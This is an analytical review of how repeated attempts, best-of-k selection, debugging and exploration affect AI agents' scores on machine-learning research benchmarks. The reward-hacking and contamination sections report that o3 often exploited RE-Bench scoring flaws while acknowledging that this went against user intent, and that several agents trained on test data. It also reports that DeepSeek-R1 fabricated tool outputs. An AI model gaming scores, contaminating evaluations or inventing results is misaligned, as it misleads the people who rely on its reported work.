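In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

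People therefore reached the same point sooner with the newer model. We can't tell from this whether Fable 5 would keep improving the script alone for eight hours, because a person who sees an agent repeating itself can suggest something else to try.

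## Scores when many attempts are made and the best is kept

An evaluator can run the same agent several times from scratch and count its best result, instead of giving it more time on one attempt. On MLE-bench and RE-Bench, scores kept rising with more attempts, for both conventional and reasoning models. How much of that gain a user would get depends on whether anyone can tell which attempt was best.

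### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make *k* attempts at each competition and check whether any of them won a medal. But the answer then depends on which *k* attempts the evaluator happened to make. Chan and colleagues had 16 attempts by o1-preview at each MLE-bench competition and 36 by GPT-4o, and they used all of them:

pass@k = average over competitions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ].

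Here *n* is the number of attempts at a competition, *c* is the number that won a medal, and *k* is the number of attempts allowed. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts that all failed to win a medal. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups of *k* attempts with no medal.

Suppose 2 of 16 attempts won a medal. Of the 12,870 possible groups of eight attempts, 3,003 contain neither winner, so the estimate of pass@8 is 77%. A cruder method is to treat 2/16 as the true chance of a medal and calculate 1 − (14/16)⁸, which gives 66%. That method's estimates are too low on average, because overestimating the chance of a medal raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The formula above is unbiased because any group of *k* attempts is itself a fair sample of *k* attempts, so the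 average estimate over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k.

The estimate becomes unreliable as *k* approaches *n*. At *k* = *n* it gives 100% for every competition with at least one medal and 0% for the rest. Chan and colleagues therefore report the estimate only for *k* up to half of *n*.

### GPT-4o with six attempts and o1-preview with one

With six attempts per competition, GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of competitions, almost exactly what o1-preview managed with one.

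| Model in AIDE | One attempt | Several attempts | Several attempts, if all competitions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 17.0% (six) | 42% |
| o1-preview | 16.9% | 34.1% (eight) | 77% |

The last column assumes that the model has the same chance of a medal in every competition and that attempts are independent. For GPT-4o that gives 1 − (1 − 0.087)⁶, or about 42%. The real figure is far lower because GPT-4o won medals repeatedly in some competitions and hardly ever in others. Many of its extra attempts therefore went to competitions where it already had a medal or was unlikely to win one.

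If GPT-4o had a 50% chance of a medal in 13 of the 75 competitions and no chance in the other 62, it would win medals in 8.7% of single attempts and in 17.1% of competitions with six attempts at each. Both figures are very close to the real ones. GPT-4o's true chances must vary more smoothly than this, but most of its medals probably came from a small group of competitions.

Clustering also limits how much further attempts can add. A competition with a 50% chance of a medal per attempt has a 98% chance of yielding at least one in six attempts, so a seventh helps mainly in competitions where the chance is low. Better scaffolds have since scored higher than repeated attempts did in 2024. Rank and colleagues cite later work that reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions.

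### New ability or better reliability?

With one attempt, o1-preview matches the 17% that GPT-4o reaches with six. This may be because reasoning training made o1-preview more reliable at tasks GPT-4o could already solve in some attempts.

Chan and colleagues report that six attempts roughly doubled the medal rates of both o1-preview and GPT-4o, so o1-preview's rate was still about twice as high. If o1-preview were only more reliable in the same competitions, GPT-4o should catch up with more attempts, because repetition makes up for poor reliability, but it didn't within six. The simple model above fits o1-preview's results with about 26 competitions in which each attempt has just under a 50% chance of a medal. For GPT-4o, it fits half as many competitions at about the same chance. This suggests that o1-preview could win medals in more competitions.

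Invalid submissions probably don't explain the remaining gap either. GPT-4o failed to make a valid submission in 45% of attempts, but if those failures were independent, six attempts would all fail less than 1% of the time. The failures may well be correlated, though, since some datasets are harder to handle than others.

Equal medal rates also don't show that the two models won medals in the same competitions. As with the AI Security Institute's measure of reach, GPT-4o may seem unable to win a medal in a competition only because its chance per attempt is low.

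Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, asked a similar question about exams and puzzles. They ran four conventional and five reasoning models five times on each problem in eight benchmarks, then compared the weakest model's pass@5 with the best reasoning model's average single-attempt accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the weakest model, GPT-4o, came within 3.5 points. The gap was 5.5 points on SpatialMap, a test of spatial reasoning, but it was large on two mathematics benchmarks and on two sets of hard search problems, one about logic and one about finding the shortest route.

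The two benchmarks with small gaps are both multiple-choice. Random guessing among four options would find the right answer at least once in five tries 76% of the time, so pass@5 on such a test is a poor measure of ability. The four benchmarks with large gaps require answers that are hard to guess. A Kaggle medal is also hard to win by guessing, which fits with GPT-4o's failure to catch up on MLE-bench.

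### What the attempts cost

With six attempts, GPT-4o matched the medal rate that o1-preview reached with one, but it used much more GPU time. Each attempt takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, so GPT-4o's six could take 10,800. An evaluator with enough machines could finish either set in a day, and elapsed time would then not show the difference. Model charges would be lower for GPT-4o only if each of its attempts cost less than a sixth as much as o1-preview's.

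Giving each model the same number of attempts doesn't equalise the cost, because each o1-preview call involves longer reasoning. A fair comparison would give each model the same dollar budget, including GPU time, and allow as many attempts as that budget covers.

Repetition looks better when compared with a longer run of the same model. Each additional attempt adds less to pass@k than the one before, so GPT-4o's pass@4 must lie above a straight line between its pass@1 and pass@6. That puts it at 13.7% or more for 96 hours of total running time, compared with 11.8% for a single 100-hour run. However, on three benchmarks outside machine learning research, the AI Security Institute found that one long run usually beat ten short ones.

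However, the MLE-bench comparison favors the four short runs because they count as a success if any of them won a medal, while the agent in the 100-hour run had to choose one submission.

### Choosing which attempt to submit

Pass@k assumes a judge who knows the right answers and checks every attempt. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can do something at all, such as in a test for dangerous capabilities. The score is less useful to someone who has six finished models and may submit only one.

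Best-of-k measures the result of making k attempts and keeping the one that scores best on a measure available during the work. For medals, best-of-k can equal pass@k but never exceed it. The gap between them depends on how well that measure predicts the final score.

An agent's ability to pick its best attempt therefore also depends on the feedback available in each benchmark. An agent with ten PaperBench replications would have no dependable way to pick the best one, but on OpenAI's revised MLE-bench it could choose among three candidates by their test-set scores.

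### Why RE-Bench suits best-of-k

RE-Bench is the most favourable case for keeping the best of many attempts, because agents can usually check their real score while they work. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR scored one hour of work by running the agent twice for 30 minutes and keeping the better result. A two-hour score is the best of four such runs, and a 16-hour score is the best of 32. METR chose 30 minutes after a little experimentation.

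METR extended its human results in the same way. It collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and simulated 16 hours of human work by taking the better of two people's attempts. People averaged 0.64 after eight hours, on a scale where the starting code scores 0 and a reference solution by an expert with much more time scores 1.

The agents' scores did not level off with more attempts, although METR's researchers had expected them to because they thought the tasks were far too hard for late-2024 models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. joelbkr recalls perhaps a slight flattening between 12 and 20 attempts, which went away when METR collected more data.

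If the scores of single runs follow a normal distribution, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The gap grows to 1.03 for the best of 4, 1.42 for 8, 1.77 for 16 and 2.07 for 32. Each doubling adds less than the one before, so a plot of the best score against the number of runs should bend even on a logarithmic scale. A curve that stays straight suggests that unusually high scores are more common than a normal distribution would predict.

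Even if scores follow a straight line on that logarithmic scale, each equal gain takes twice as many extra runs as the last. Going from one run to two takes one extra run, while going from 16 to 32 takes 16 more for the same gain. A reader who commented on joelbkr's essay expects the gains from best-of-k to be somewhat worse than logarithmic in general.

Best-of-k can also reward luck on RE-Bench. METR left out one of the seven tasks, a small experiment on scaling laws, because models often do well on it by happening to pick good numbers. With enough attempts, some run will do this, and best-of-k will keep it.

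### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on RE-Bench

METR used this procedure on two models from the same family, the conventional DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both ran in AIDE with 30-minute attempts, so this is one of the closer comparisons of a conventional and a reasoning model on research tasks.

R1 did only marginally better than V3, which METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) calls surprising. R1 performed like a human expert at the 28th percentile with 16 hours per task, while V3 had reached the 24th percentile with eight. According to METR, both models needed about 16 hours to match o1's one-hour performance. This comparison is less exact because o1 made longer attempts when its budget was two hours or more. Small differences in ranking are also uncertain, since each model's report describes it as level with or slightly ahead of GPT-4o in the summary but behind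 GPT-4o in the results.

R1 was much better than V3 at self-contained programming, scoring 30 percentage points higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. It scored only 7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which requires changes to real repositories. Slow thinking doesn't seem to explain R1's poor RE-Bench result, since it divided its time between thinking and running code much as other models did. METR noticed that R1 sometimes made up the output of a tool it had never called, ignored the required format, and recovered badly from its mistakes. METR thinks basic training for agent work could have helped a lot.

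This result is a counterexample to the idea that a long chain of thought by itself makes a better research agent, but it dates from early 2025. METR later found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. By then METR was using RE-Bench as one of three task sets to estimate how long a task an agent can complete.

### Extra attempts inside AIDE

An agent can also make extra attempts at individual steps of a run. In the master's thesis *Scaling Inference Time Compute for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Osman (2025) tried three ways of doing this on ten of the easier MLE-bench competitions. The models were small "distilled" versions of R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by training existing open models on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning, so they learned to imitate a reasoning model without going through reinforcement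 learning themselves.

In *self-consistency*, the model writes three scripts at each step, AIDE runs them, and the first one that works goes into the tree. In *self-reflection*, the model reviews each new draft for small mistakes and corrects them before AIDE runs it. In *task decomposition*, the model writes a detailed plan, then writes the script one part at a time.

| Model and method | Valid submissions | Medal rate per attempt | Medal rate with six attempts |
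|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, standard AIDE | 40.0% | 5.0 ± 2.2% | 10% |
| 14B, self-reflection | 48.3% | 8.3 ± 3.1% | 20% |
| 14B, self-consistency | 47.5% | 10.0 ± 4.1% | 20% |
| 32B, standard AIDE | 63.3% | 11.7 ± 1.7% | 20% |
| 32B, self-reflection | 55.0% | 5.0 ± 2.2% | 10% |
| 32B, self-consistency | 80.0% | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 10% |
| 32B, task decomposition | 68.3% | 15.0 ± 2.2% | 30% |
| o4-mini, standard AIDE | 90.0% | 20.0 ± 2.6% | 30% |

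The 7B model won no medals with any method Osman tried. About four in five of its attempts produced no valid submission, and when it drafted three scripts instead of one, usually all three were broken.

Osman's main claim is that task decomposition let the 32B model match o4-mini, at 30% with six attempts. But with ten competitions, the difference between 20% and 30% is one competition. Per attempt, decomposition beat standard AIDE by 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, and was 5 points behind o4-mini. It also needed more model calls for every script, and Osman doesn't compare it with standard AIDE using equal compute. So I would treat the gain as a promising hint at most.

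The evidence that self-reflection hurt the 32B model is somewhat stronger, because its score fell by 6.7 points with the same standard error. Osman attributes this to the model "correcting" code that was already right.

Self-consistency raised the 32B model's valid submissions from 63% to 80% but did not win it more medals. Osman attributes the lack of additional medals to the selection rule, which kept the first working script of the three. A larger model often writes several working scripts, so this rule can discard one that would have scored higher. The agent could have kept the script with the best validation score instead, but Osman used the simpler rule throughout, partly to save time.

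The self-consistency figures are also an extreme case of clustering. The 32B model won exactly one medal in each pass through the ten competitions, and its medal rate with six attempts was still 10%, so it must have won the same competition every time.

The number of attempts may differ between rows. A rate of 47.5% is impossible with 60 attempts, because it would need 28.5 valid submissions.

### Lucky validation scores

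When the script with the best validation score is kept, that score is likely to overstate the script's quality. A validation score depends on both quality and luck, and the highest of many scores is likely to be partly due to good luck.

Suppose the true quality of *k* scripts varies with standard deviation *σ_q*, and the validation scores add independent errors with standard deviation *σ_e*. Let *m_k* be the expected best of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.42 for eight. If both quality and error are normally distributed, then on average

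apparent gain = m_k × √(σ_q² + σ_e²),

real gain = m_k × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

If both standard deviations are one point, the best of eight scripts appears to be 2.0 points better than average but is really 1.0 point better. Picking the script that is truly best would gain 1.4 points. With 32 scripts, the apparent gain is 2.9 points and the real gain is 1.5. More attempts still help in this model, but the agent overestimates its performance by a larger margin.

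Picking the script with the best validation score is less reliable if a few scripts have badly wrong scores. A common bug in machine learning lets information from the validation data leak into training, which makes the script look almost perfect. If 2% of scripts have such a bug, the chance that at least one does is 18% among 10 scripts and 87% among 100, and the faulty script will usually be selected. A longer search can therefore make the final submission worse. GPT-4o's medal count fell at some points in its 100-hour runs, but Chan and colleagues don't say how often such leaks were responsible.

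An agent could protect itself by setting aside a second validation set and using it only to compare the last few candidates. This leaves less data for training, and it works only if the bug doesn't also affect the second set.

### Reward hacking on research tasks

An agent that can see its score may be able to raise it by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broader set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of around 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run.

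METR offers several possible reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring function, which makes flaws easier to find and may also prompt the model to exploit one. The RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR used different scaffolds. The first reason is a problem for best-of-k, because access to the score is what makes RE-Bench suitable for it.

o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. After it had planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. Among its human experts, who could earn more money with a higher score, METR knows of only one comparable case.

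Best-of-k makes exploits a much larger problem, because a successful exploit usually scores better than any honest solution. If 5% of runs contain one, the best of 16 runs will be an exploit 56% of the time. METR excludes the successful exploits it finds from its published scores, though it may miss some. It looks for them by reading the highest-scoring runs and by having a language model review the logs. In a set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, these two methods found five cases in total. Both found the same two, and each missed at least one that the other found.

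Reward hacking varies among reasoning models. METR also saw it in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had the impression that o3 did it substantially more than earlier models. It noticed no cheating by DeepSeek-R1 on RE-Bench in a brief review of some of the runs. METR suspects that reinforcement learning causes reward hacking, since it reinforces whatever gets a high reward. The steady rise on RE-Bench came from models older than o3, so exploits are less likely to explain it, but anyone repeating that experiment with a current model would have to check the top runs by hand.

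### Contamination on PostTrainBench

On PostTrainBench, the main form of cheating was training on test questions or close copies of them. Rank and colleagues had a language model review the newer agents' code and data, and it flagged 23 cases across five agents. Twelve of these came from Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs, which is one run in seven if each flag belongs to a different run.

Eight of the 12 flags came from the coding test HumanEval. Opus 4.6 made 12 runs on that test, three for each base model, and none of its runs with SmolLM3-3B were flagged. So eight of its nine HumanEval runs with the other three base models appear to have been contaminated.

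Opus 4.6 was also the highest-scoring agent on the benchmark, at 23.2%. The flags didn't raise its score, because a flagged run receives the base model's score. Any contamination that the reviewer missed would have raised it, and the reviewer may also have flagged some legitimate runs.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break rules more often because they are better at finding things to exploit. I don't think their data support this very well. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and was never flagged for breaking rules, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 were both flagged despite scoring around 10%, barely above the untrained base models. Some violations may also have been accidental, since GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on function-calling data without recognising that it was the evaluation data.

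PostTrainBench averages its three runs per task, which limits the effect of a single undetected contaminated run. Keeping only the best model from three runs would increase that effect. If one run in seven were contaminated at random, 37% of groups of three would contain at least one contaminated run, and a contaminated run would probably be the one kept because its score is inflated.

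## Debugging as a source of the gains

Reasoning models may score higher on research benchmarks because more of their runs end in working code. A script that crashes scores nothing, however good the idea, so a model can win more medals by fixing its crashes. If this were the whole explanation, reasoning and conventional models would do equally well whenever both produced a valid result.

### Splitting the MLE-bench gain into three stages

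To win a medal on MLE-bench, an agent has to write a submission file, the file has to be valid, and the predictions in it have to be good enough. The medal rate is therefore a product:

P(medal) = P(made) × P(valid | made) × P(medal | valid).

In the experiments by Chan and colleagues, o1-preview made a submission in 98.4% of its AIDE runs, made a valid one in 82.8% and won a medal in 16.9%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 70.7%, 54.9% and 8.7%. This means 84.1% of o1-preview's submissions were valid (82.8 / 98.4), compared with 77.7% of GPT-4o's. Among runs with a valid submission, o1-preview won a medal in 20.4% (16.9 / 82.8) and GPT-4o in 15.8%.

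| Stage | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission made | 70.7% | 98.4% | 1.39 | 0.331 | 50% |
| Valid, if made | 77.7% | 84.1% | 1.08 | 0.080 | 12% |
| Medal, if valid | 15.8% | 20.4% | 1.29 | 0.253 | 38% |
| Medal overall | 8.7% | 16.9% | 1.94 | 0.664 | 100% |

The three ratios multiply to give the overall ratio, so their logarithms add up, and dividing each logarithm by the total gives that stage's share. Percentage-point gains don't add up this way. If GPT-4o had matched only o1-preview's rate of valid submissions, it would have won medals in 13.1% of runs, a rise of 4.4 points. If it had matched only o1-preview's rate of medals per valid submission, it would have reached 11.2%, a rise of 2.5 points. The two rises total 6.9 points instead of 8.2, because each improvement adds more when the other is also present.

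About 62% of the gain therefore came from more runs ending in a valid submission, and half came from more runs producing any submission at all. The remaining 38%, from the higher quality of valid submissions, is much less certain. If the errors are independent, the ratio of 1.29 has a 95% interval of about 1.08 to 1.54, so that share could be anywhere from a sixth to a half of the gain.

Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o in every AIDE run to judge whether a script had failed, so o1-preview's advantage must have come from writing and repairing scripts, not from spotting failures.

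### Is this pattern specific to reasoning models?

The same calculation works for any two agents with known rates of valid submissions and medals. *MARS* (2026), a paper on a newer research agent, reports these rates for two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, in a scaffold called AIRA-dojo. Valid submissions rose from 82.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 97.8% with Gemini 3 Pro, and medals rose from 20.0% to 31.1%.

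| Change | Medal rate | Share of gain from valid submissions | Share from medals once valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview, in AIDE | 8.7% to 16.9% | 62% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B to GPT-4o, in AIDE | 3.0% to 8.7% | 66% | 34% |
| OpenHands to AIDE, with GPT-4o | 4.4% to 8.7% | 8% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, in AIRA-dojo | 20.0% to 31.1% | 39% | 61% |

The gain from Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o, both conventional models, splits in almost the same way as the gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Better models in 2024 produced working code more often, with or without reasoning training. Moving GPT-4o from OpenHands to AIDE also doubled its medals, but hardly increased its valid submissions.

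The Gemini split is rough, because the 31.1% has a standard error of 4.4 points. Still, an agent that already makes valid submissions in 97.8% of runs can't gain much by making them more often. If the number of medals per valid submission stayed constant, perfect validity would have raised GPT-4o's medal rate by 82% in 2024, but it would raise Gemini 3 Pro's by only 2%.

Results by type of competition also fit the debugging hypothesis. On tabular data, all four models in AIDE won medals at about the same rate, from 17.5% for Llama to 20.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 18.8% and o1-preview at 18.9%. But on text classification, o1-preview won medals in 11.7 ± 2.5% of attempts and GPT-4o in 1.2 ± 0.6%. Scripts for tabular data tend to be short and to use standard libraries, so there are fewer chances for bugs. They also leave less room for a clever choice of model, and the paper doesn't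 report rates of valid submissions by type, which would separate the two explanations.

### What the calculation can get wrong

Extra valid submissions may come from harder competitions, where medals are rare. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard competitions. One model makes valid submissions in all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, and wins 10 medals. A better model makes valid submissions in all 100 and wins 15 medals in the easy competitions and 5 in the hard ones. Both models win a medal with 20% of their valid submissions, so the calculation attributes the whole gain to the extra valid submissions. But half of the ten extra medals came from better solutions to the easy competitions.

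On MLE-bench, o1-preview's medal rate was 34.3% in low-complexity competitions, 8.8% in medium ones and 10.0% in high ones, compared with 19.0%, 3.2% and 5.6% for GPT-4o. Weighted by the number of competitions in each group, about 55% of o1-preview's extra medals came from the low-complexity group. Repeating the calculation within each group would partly correct for this problem, but it requires each group's rate of valid submissions, which Chan and colleagues don't report.

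The *MARS* paper also lists leaderboard results that show how misleading medals per valid submission can be. Leeroo, an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, made valid submissions in only 40.0% of runs and won a medal with every one of them. InternAgent, running DeepSeek-R1, made valid submissions in 88.9% of runs and won medals in 24.4% of runs. Leeroo's rate of medals per valid submission was almost four times as high, probably because it produced results only in the competitions that suited it and not because its solutions were that much better.

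A missing submission isn't always the result of a bug, either. Chan and colleagues saw agents in all three scaffolds run commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run early. The agents also rarely mentioned how long their code would take. Better planning could have prevented these failures without any improvement in debugging. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published research findings, separately labels unsound code, endless loops and agents that write their scripts but stop before running the experiment, whereas a count of missing submissions doesn't distinguish between any of these failures.

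### Changing only the debugging

Better debugging may also improve solutions that were already valid, since an agent that uses fewer steps for repairs has more left for improvements. Au, Acherjee and colleagues tested a change to debugging while keeping the model fixed in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026). They ran GPT-5-mini in AIDE on nine tabular competitions, ten times each, with two hours and 22 processor cores per run.

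Standard AIDE passes the full error message only to the script that repairs the failure, so other branches of the tree often repeated the same mistake. Au and colleagues added a shared list of known bugs and working fixes, which every later prompt includes. They also stopped the agent from retrying scripts that had timed out or produced no output.

| AIDE with GPT-5-mini | Standard | With shared bug list |
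|---|---|---|
| Scripts that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Scripts that hit a bug already seen in the run | 46.0% | 7.8% |
| Failures fixed at the first attempt | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Average attempts per repair | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Runs with a valid submission | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Runs in the top 10% of the leaderboard | 22 of 90 | 38 of 90 |

Although GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, it needed more than six attempts on average to repair a failure in standard AIDE. In one competition it needed 16.5, and in another it never fixed a failure on the first attempt. The median run took six steps to reach its first valid submission. With the shared list, the median was zero, so the first script usually worked.

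Au and colleagues changed only how the agent handles bugs, but by the calculation above, just 38% of the gain in top-10% results came from an increase in valid submissions. Most of the rest came from one competition, where standard AIDE made valid submissions in nine of ten runs but never reached the top 10%. With the bug list, all ten runs reached it. In the other eight competitions, the share of valid submissions that reached the top 10% hardly changed (34% before and 35% after), so nearly all of the gain there came from more valid submissions.

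Results in a second scaffold, ML-Master, were similar. All 90 runs were valid with and without the list. Top-10% results rose from 18 to 29 with the list, but ten of the eleven extra results came from one competition. So better debugging mostly produces more valid submissions, but it can occasionally also greatly improve the quality of valid ones, perhaps by making a stronger method usable. Debugging may therefore also account for some of the 38% of o1-preview's gain that the MLE-bench calculation assigns to quality.

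### Broken scripts and final scores

If debugging drives scores, models with fewer broken scripts should do better. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) counted broken scripts for DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of their 19 tasks starts from a record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agent has to match the next record, sometimes with hints, and its score is the share of the human speed-up it recovers.

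Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the fewest broken scripts but scored poorly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its code was robust because it did not correctly implement the faster methods. A low crash rate can therefore mean that a model avoids difficult changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had by far the most broken scripts, which eventually outnumbered its working ones. Its average score was similar to o3-mini's, but the average of the middle half of its runs was close to zero. Some of its scripts worked very well, but crashes ruined many others.

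R1 had more broken scripts than o3-mini in the two versions of the search that included repair steps, which suggests it was worse at fixing its own mistakes. R1 also failed relatively often on *MLE-Dojo* (2025), a set of interactive machine learning tasks, but it was among the stronger models there.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents need a separate debugging step. Two versions of their search abandon broken scripts and continue from the best working one. With a pseudocode hint, o3-mini recovered 43% and 40% of the speed-up in these versions, compared with 41% in AIDE, which repairs broken scripts. The general pattern was similar for the other models. However, every search on this benchmark starts from a working script. On MLE-bench the agent starts without one, so a search that never repairs its drafts has no working script to continue from until one of those drafts runs.

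None of these studies reports repair rates for a reasoning model and a conventional model in the same scaffold, which would test the hypothesis most directly. More recent work suggests that crashes are no longer the main problem for the best models. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains smaller models for research tasks, sorted failed runs into six classes. Its untrained baseline models mostly got stuck in loops, making one ineffective edit after another until they ran out of steps. Frontier models avoided these loops and often failed because their working solution scored below the task's baseline. Errors that the agent never fixed caused only a small share of failures.

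That is a change from early 2025, when problems with scripts were still a common cause of failure. They accounted for 23.8% of failures in *EXP-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents can carry out published experiments. Typical examples were a model name that the library didn't recognise and a missing file of trained weights.

### Code written, executed and matched on PaperBench

PaperBench's rubric has three types of item: *code development* (is the code correct?), *execution* (did it run?) and *result match* (do the results agree with the paper?). Starace and colleagues report a separate score for each type, which can show where in the process a model loses points.

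| Agent | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic scaffold** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (conventional) | 35.4 ± 0.8% | 1.8 ± 0.7% | 0.7 ± 0.3% |
| GPT-4o (conventional) | 7.7 ± 0.0% | 0.1 ± 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (conventional) | 5.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 19.5 ± 1.2% | 5.7 ± 0.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 9.8 ± 0.0% | 1.0 ± 0.8% | 0.0% |
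| o3-mini (reasoning) | 5.1 ± 0.8% | 0.6 ± 0.1% | 0.4 ± 0.4% |
| **IterativeAgent** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.5 ± 1.6% | 1.1 ± 0.1% | 0.9 ± 0.4% |
| o3-mini | 16.4 ± 1.4% | 0.6 ± 0.4% | 0.3 ± 0.1% |
| o1 | 43.3 ± 1.1% | 4.5 ± 1.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, 36 hours | 42.4 ± 1.0% | 7.4 ± 1.1% | 1.4 ± 0.1% |
| **People** (best of three, three papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Every model missed nearly all the points for execution and results. In the basic scaffold, Claude wrote almost twice as much correct code as o1, but o1's execution score was three times Claude's. Dividing the execution score by the code score gives 0.29 for o1, 0.12 for o3-mini and 0.10 for R1, compared with 0.05 for Claude, 0.01 for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini. All three reasoning models have higher ratios than all three conventional ones, as the debugging hypothesis predicts.

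This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two scores cover different items, R1's execution score is barely larger than its standard error, and o3-mini's ratio falls to 0.04 with IterativeAgent, the same as Claude's. Only o1 has a clear advantage in both scaffolds.

The table also shows that o1's large gain from IterativeAgent came from writing more of the code, not from getting more of it to run. Its code score more than doubled, while its execution score did not rise. In the 36-hour runs, the code score did not change and the execution score rose by 2.9 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.9.

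Low execution scores can have causes other than broken code. A submission without a script to reproduce the results gets zero for both execution and results, and the scripts that agents did write ran for only minutes on average, so many of the experiments probably never started. The automated grader was also least accurate on code development, where the models scored highest. Its F1 score was 0.72 there, compared with 0.82 for execution and 0.94 for results.

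### Can thinking replace running the code?

A model that thinks for long enough might find its bugs before running any code, and o1 sometimes seemed to work this way. While developing PaperBench, Starace and colleagues noticed that reasoning models such as o1 were especially likely to attempt the whole task in a single huge final message containing several pieces of code.

Jiang and colleagues tested o1-preview on the 22 low-complexity competitions in MLE-bench, with and without AIDE, which lets a model run its code and revise it. Without AIDE, o1-preview made valid submissions in 63.6 ± 4.5% of runs and won medals in 7.6 ± 2.6%. With AIDE, the figures were 92.4 ± 2.6% and 36.4 ± 7.9%. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a conventional model, won medals in 19.0 ± 1.3% of its runs with AIDE on the same competitions, a higher rate than o1-preview's without AIDE.

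About three quarters of o1-preview's gain from AIDE came from more medals per valid submission. That share is too large to attribute to bug fixing alone, since AIDE also refines working scripts and keeps the best one.

Some bugs are also impossible to find by thinking. One of the errors on Au and colleagues' shared list comes from an option that the installed version of a machine learning library no longer accepts. A model can't deduce which version is installed, but one failed run reveals the problem. This may be why DeepSeek V4 Flash's scripts failed about as often at max effort as at medium in the MLEvolve experiment. In AI4AI-Bench, by contrast, where agents could decide when to run a test, GPT-5.6 models produced a usable result more often at higher effort.

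Reasoning models may instead make better use of what they learn from running code. *MLE-Dojo* provides the closest comparison by tracking scores at each step of a run. Conventional models were sometimes ahead early on but improved little afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved gradually and finished higher, while o3-mini reached a high score within about five steps and stayed there. More than 90% of o3-mini's actions ran code without checking it first. The later gains could come from refining working solutions as well as from repairing broken ones, so they only partly support debugging as the explanation.

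Better feedback still helps recent models. *DDBench* (2026) tests debugging in distributed systems, which run across several machines, rather than in machine learning. When ten models received debugging information beyond a bug's symptoms, their average success rate rose from 48.0% to 62.7% on 15 bugs that involved several processes. On 14 simpler bugs confined to one process, it rose from 67.9% to 77.1%. Extra information seems to help more when the fault could be in more places.

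The feedback also has to explain what went wrong. In another experiment, Au and colleagues rewarded ML-Master for tuning its models' settings, which pushed it towards a method that crashed. ML-Master's memory recorded that the scripts had failed but not why, so the agent kept trying variants of the same broken approach.

Newer scaffolds let the model investigate a failure itself. In AIDE, the model writes each fix in a single response, whereas *AIRA2* (2026), a scaffold from Meta, lets an agent run commands and see the results while it works on a fix. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, AIRA2 reached an average percentile of 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for the best earlier agent. AIRA2 also runs experiments on several GPUs at once and measures validation scores more reliably, so interactive debugging accounts for only part of the improvement.

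## Exploration as a source of the gains

Extra compute may raise scores because it lets an agent try more approaches, and more varied ones. A search can improve by producing more candidate solutions, by making them more diverse, or by using a better rule to choose which one to develop further. These don't always change together. For example, ten scripts that differ only in their learning rate add candidates but little diversity.

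Suppose any given approach has a 30% chance of suiting a task, and a script that uses a suitable approach wins a medal half the time. Five scripts that all use the same approach win at least one medal with probability

0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 29%,

while five scripts with five unrelated approaches do so with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.5)⁵ = 56%.

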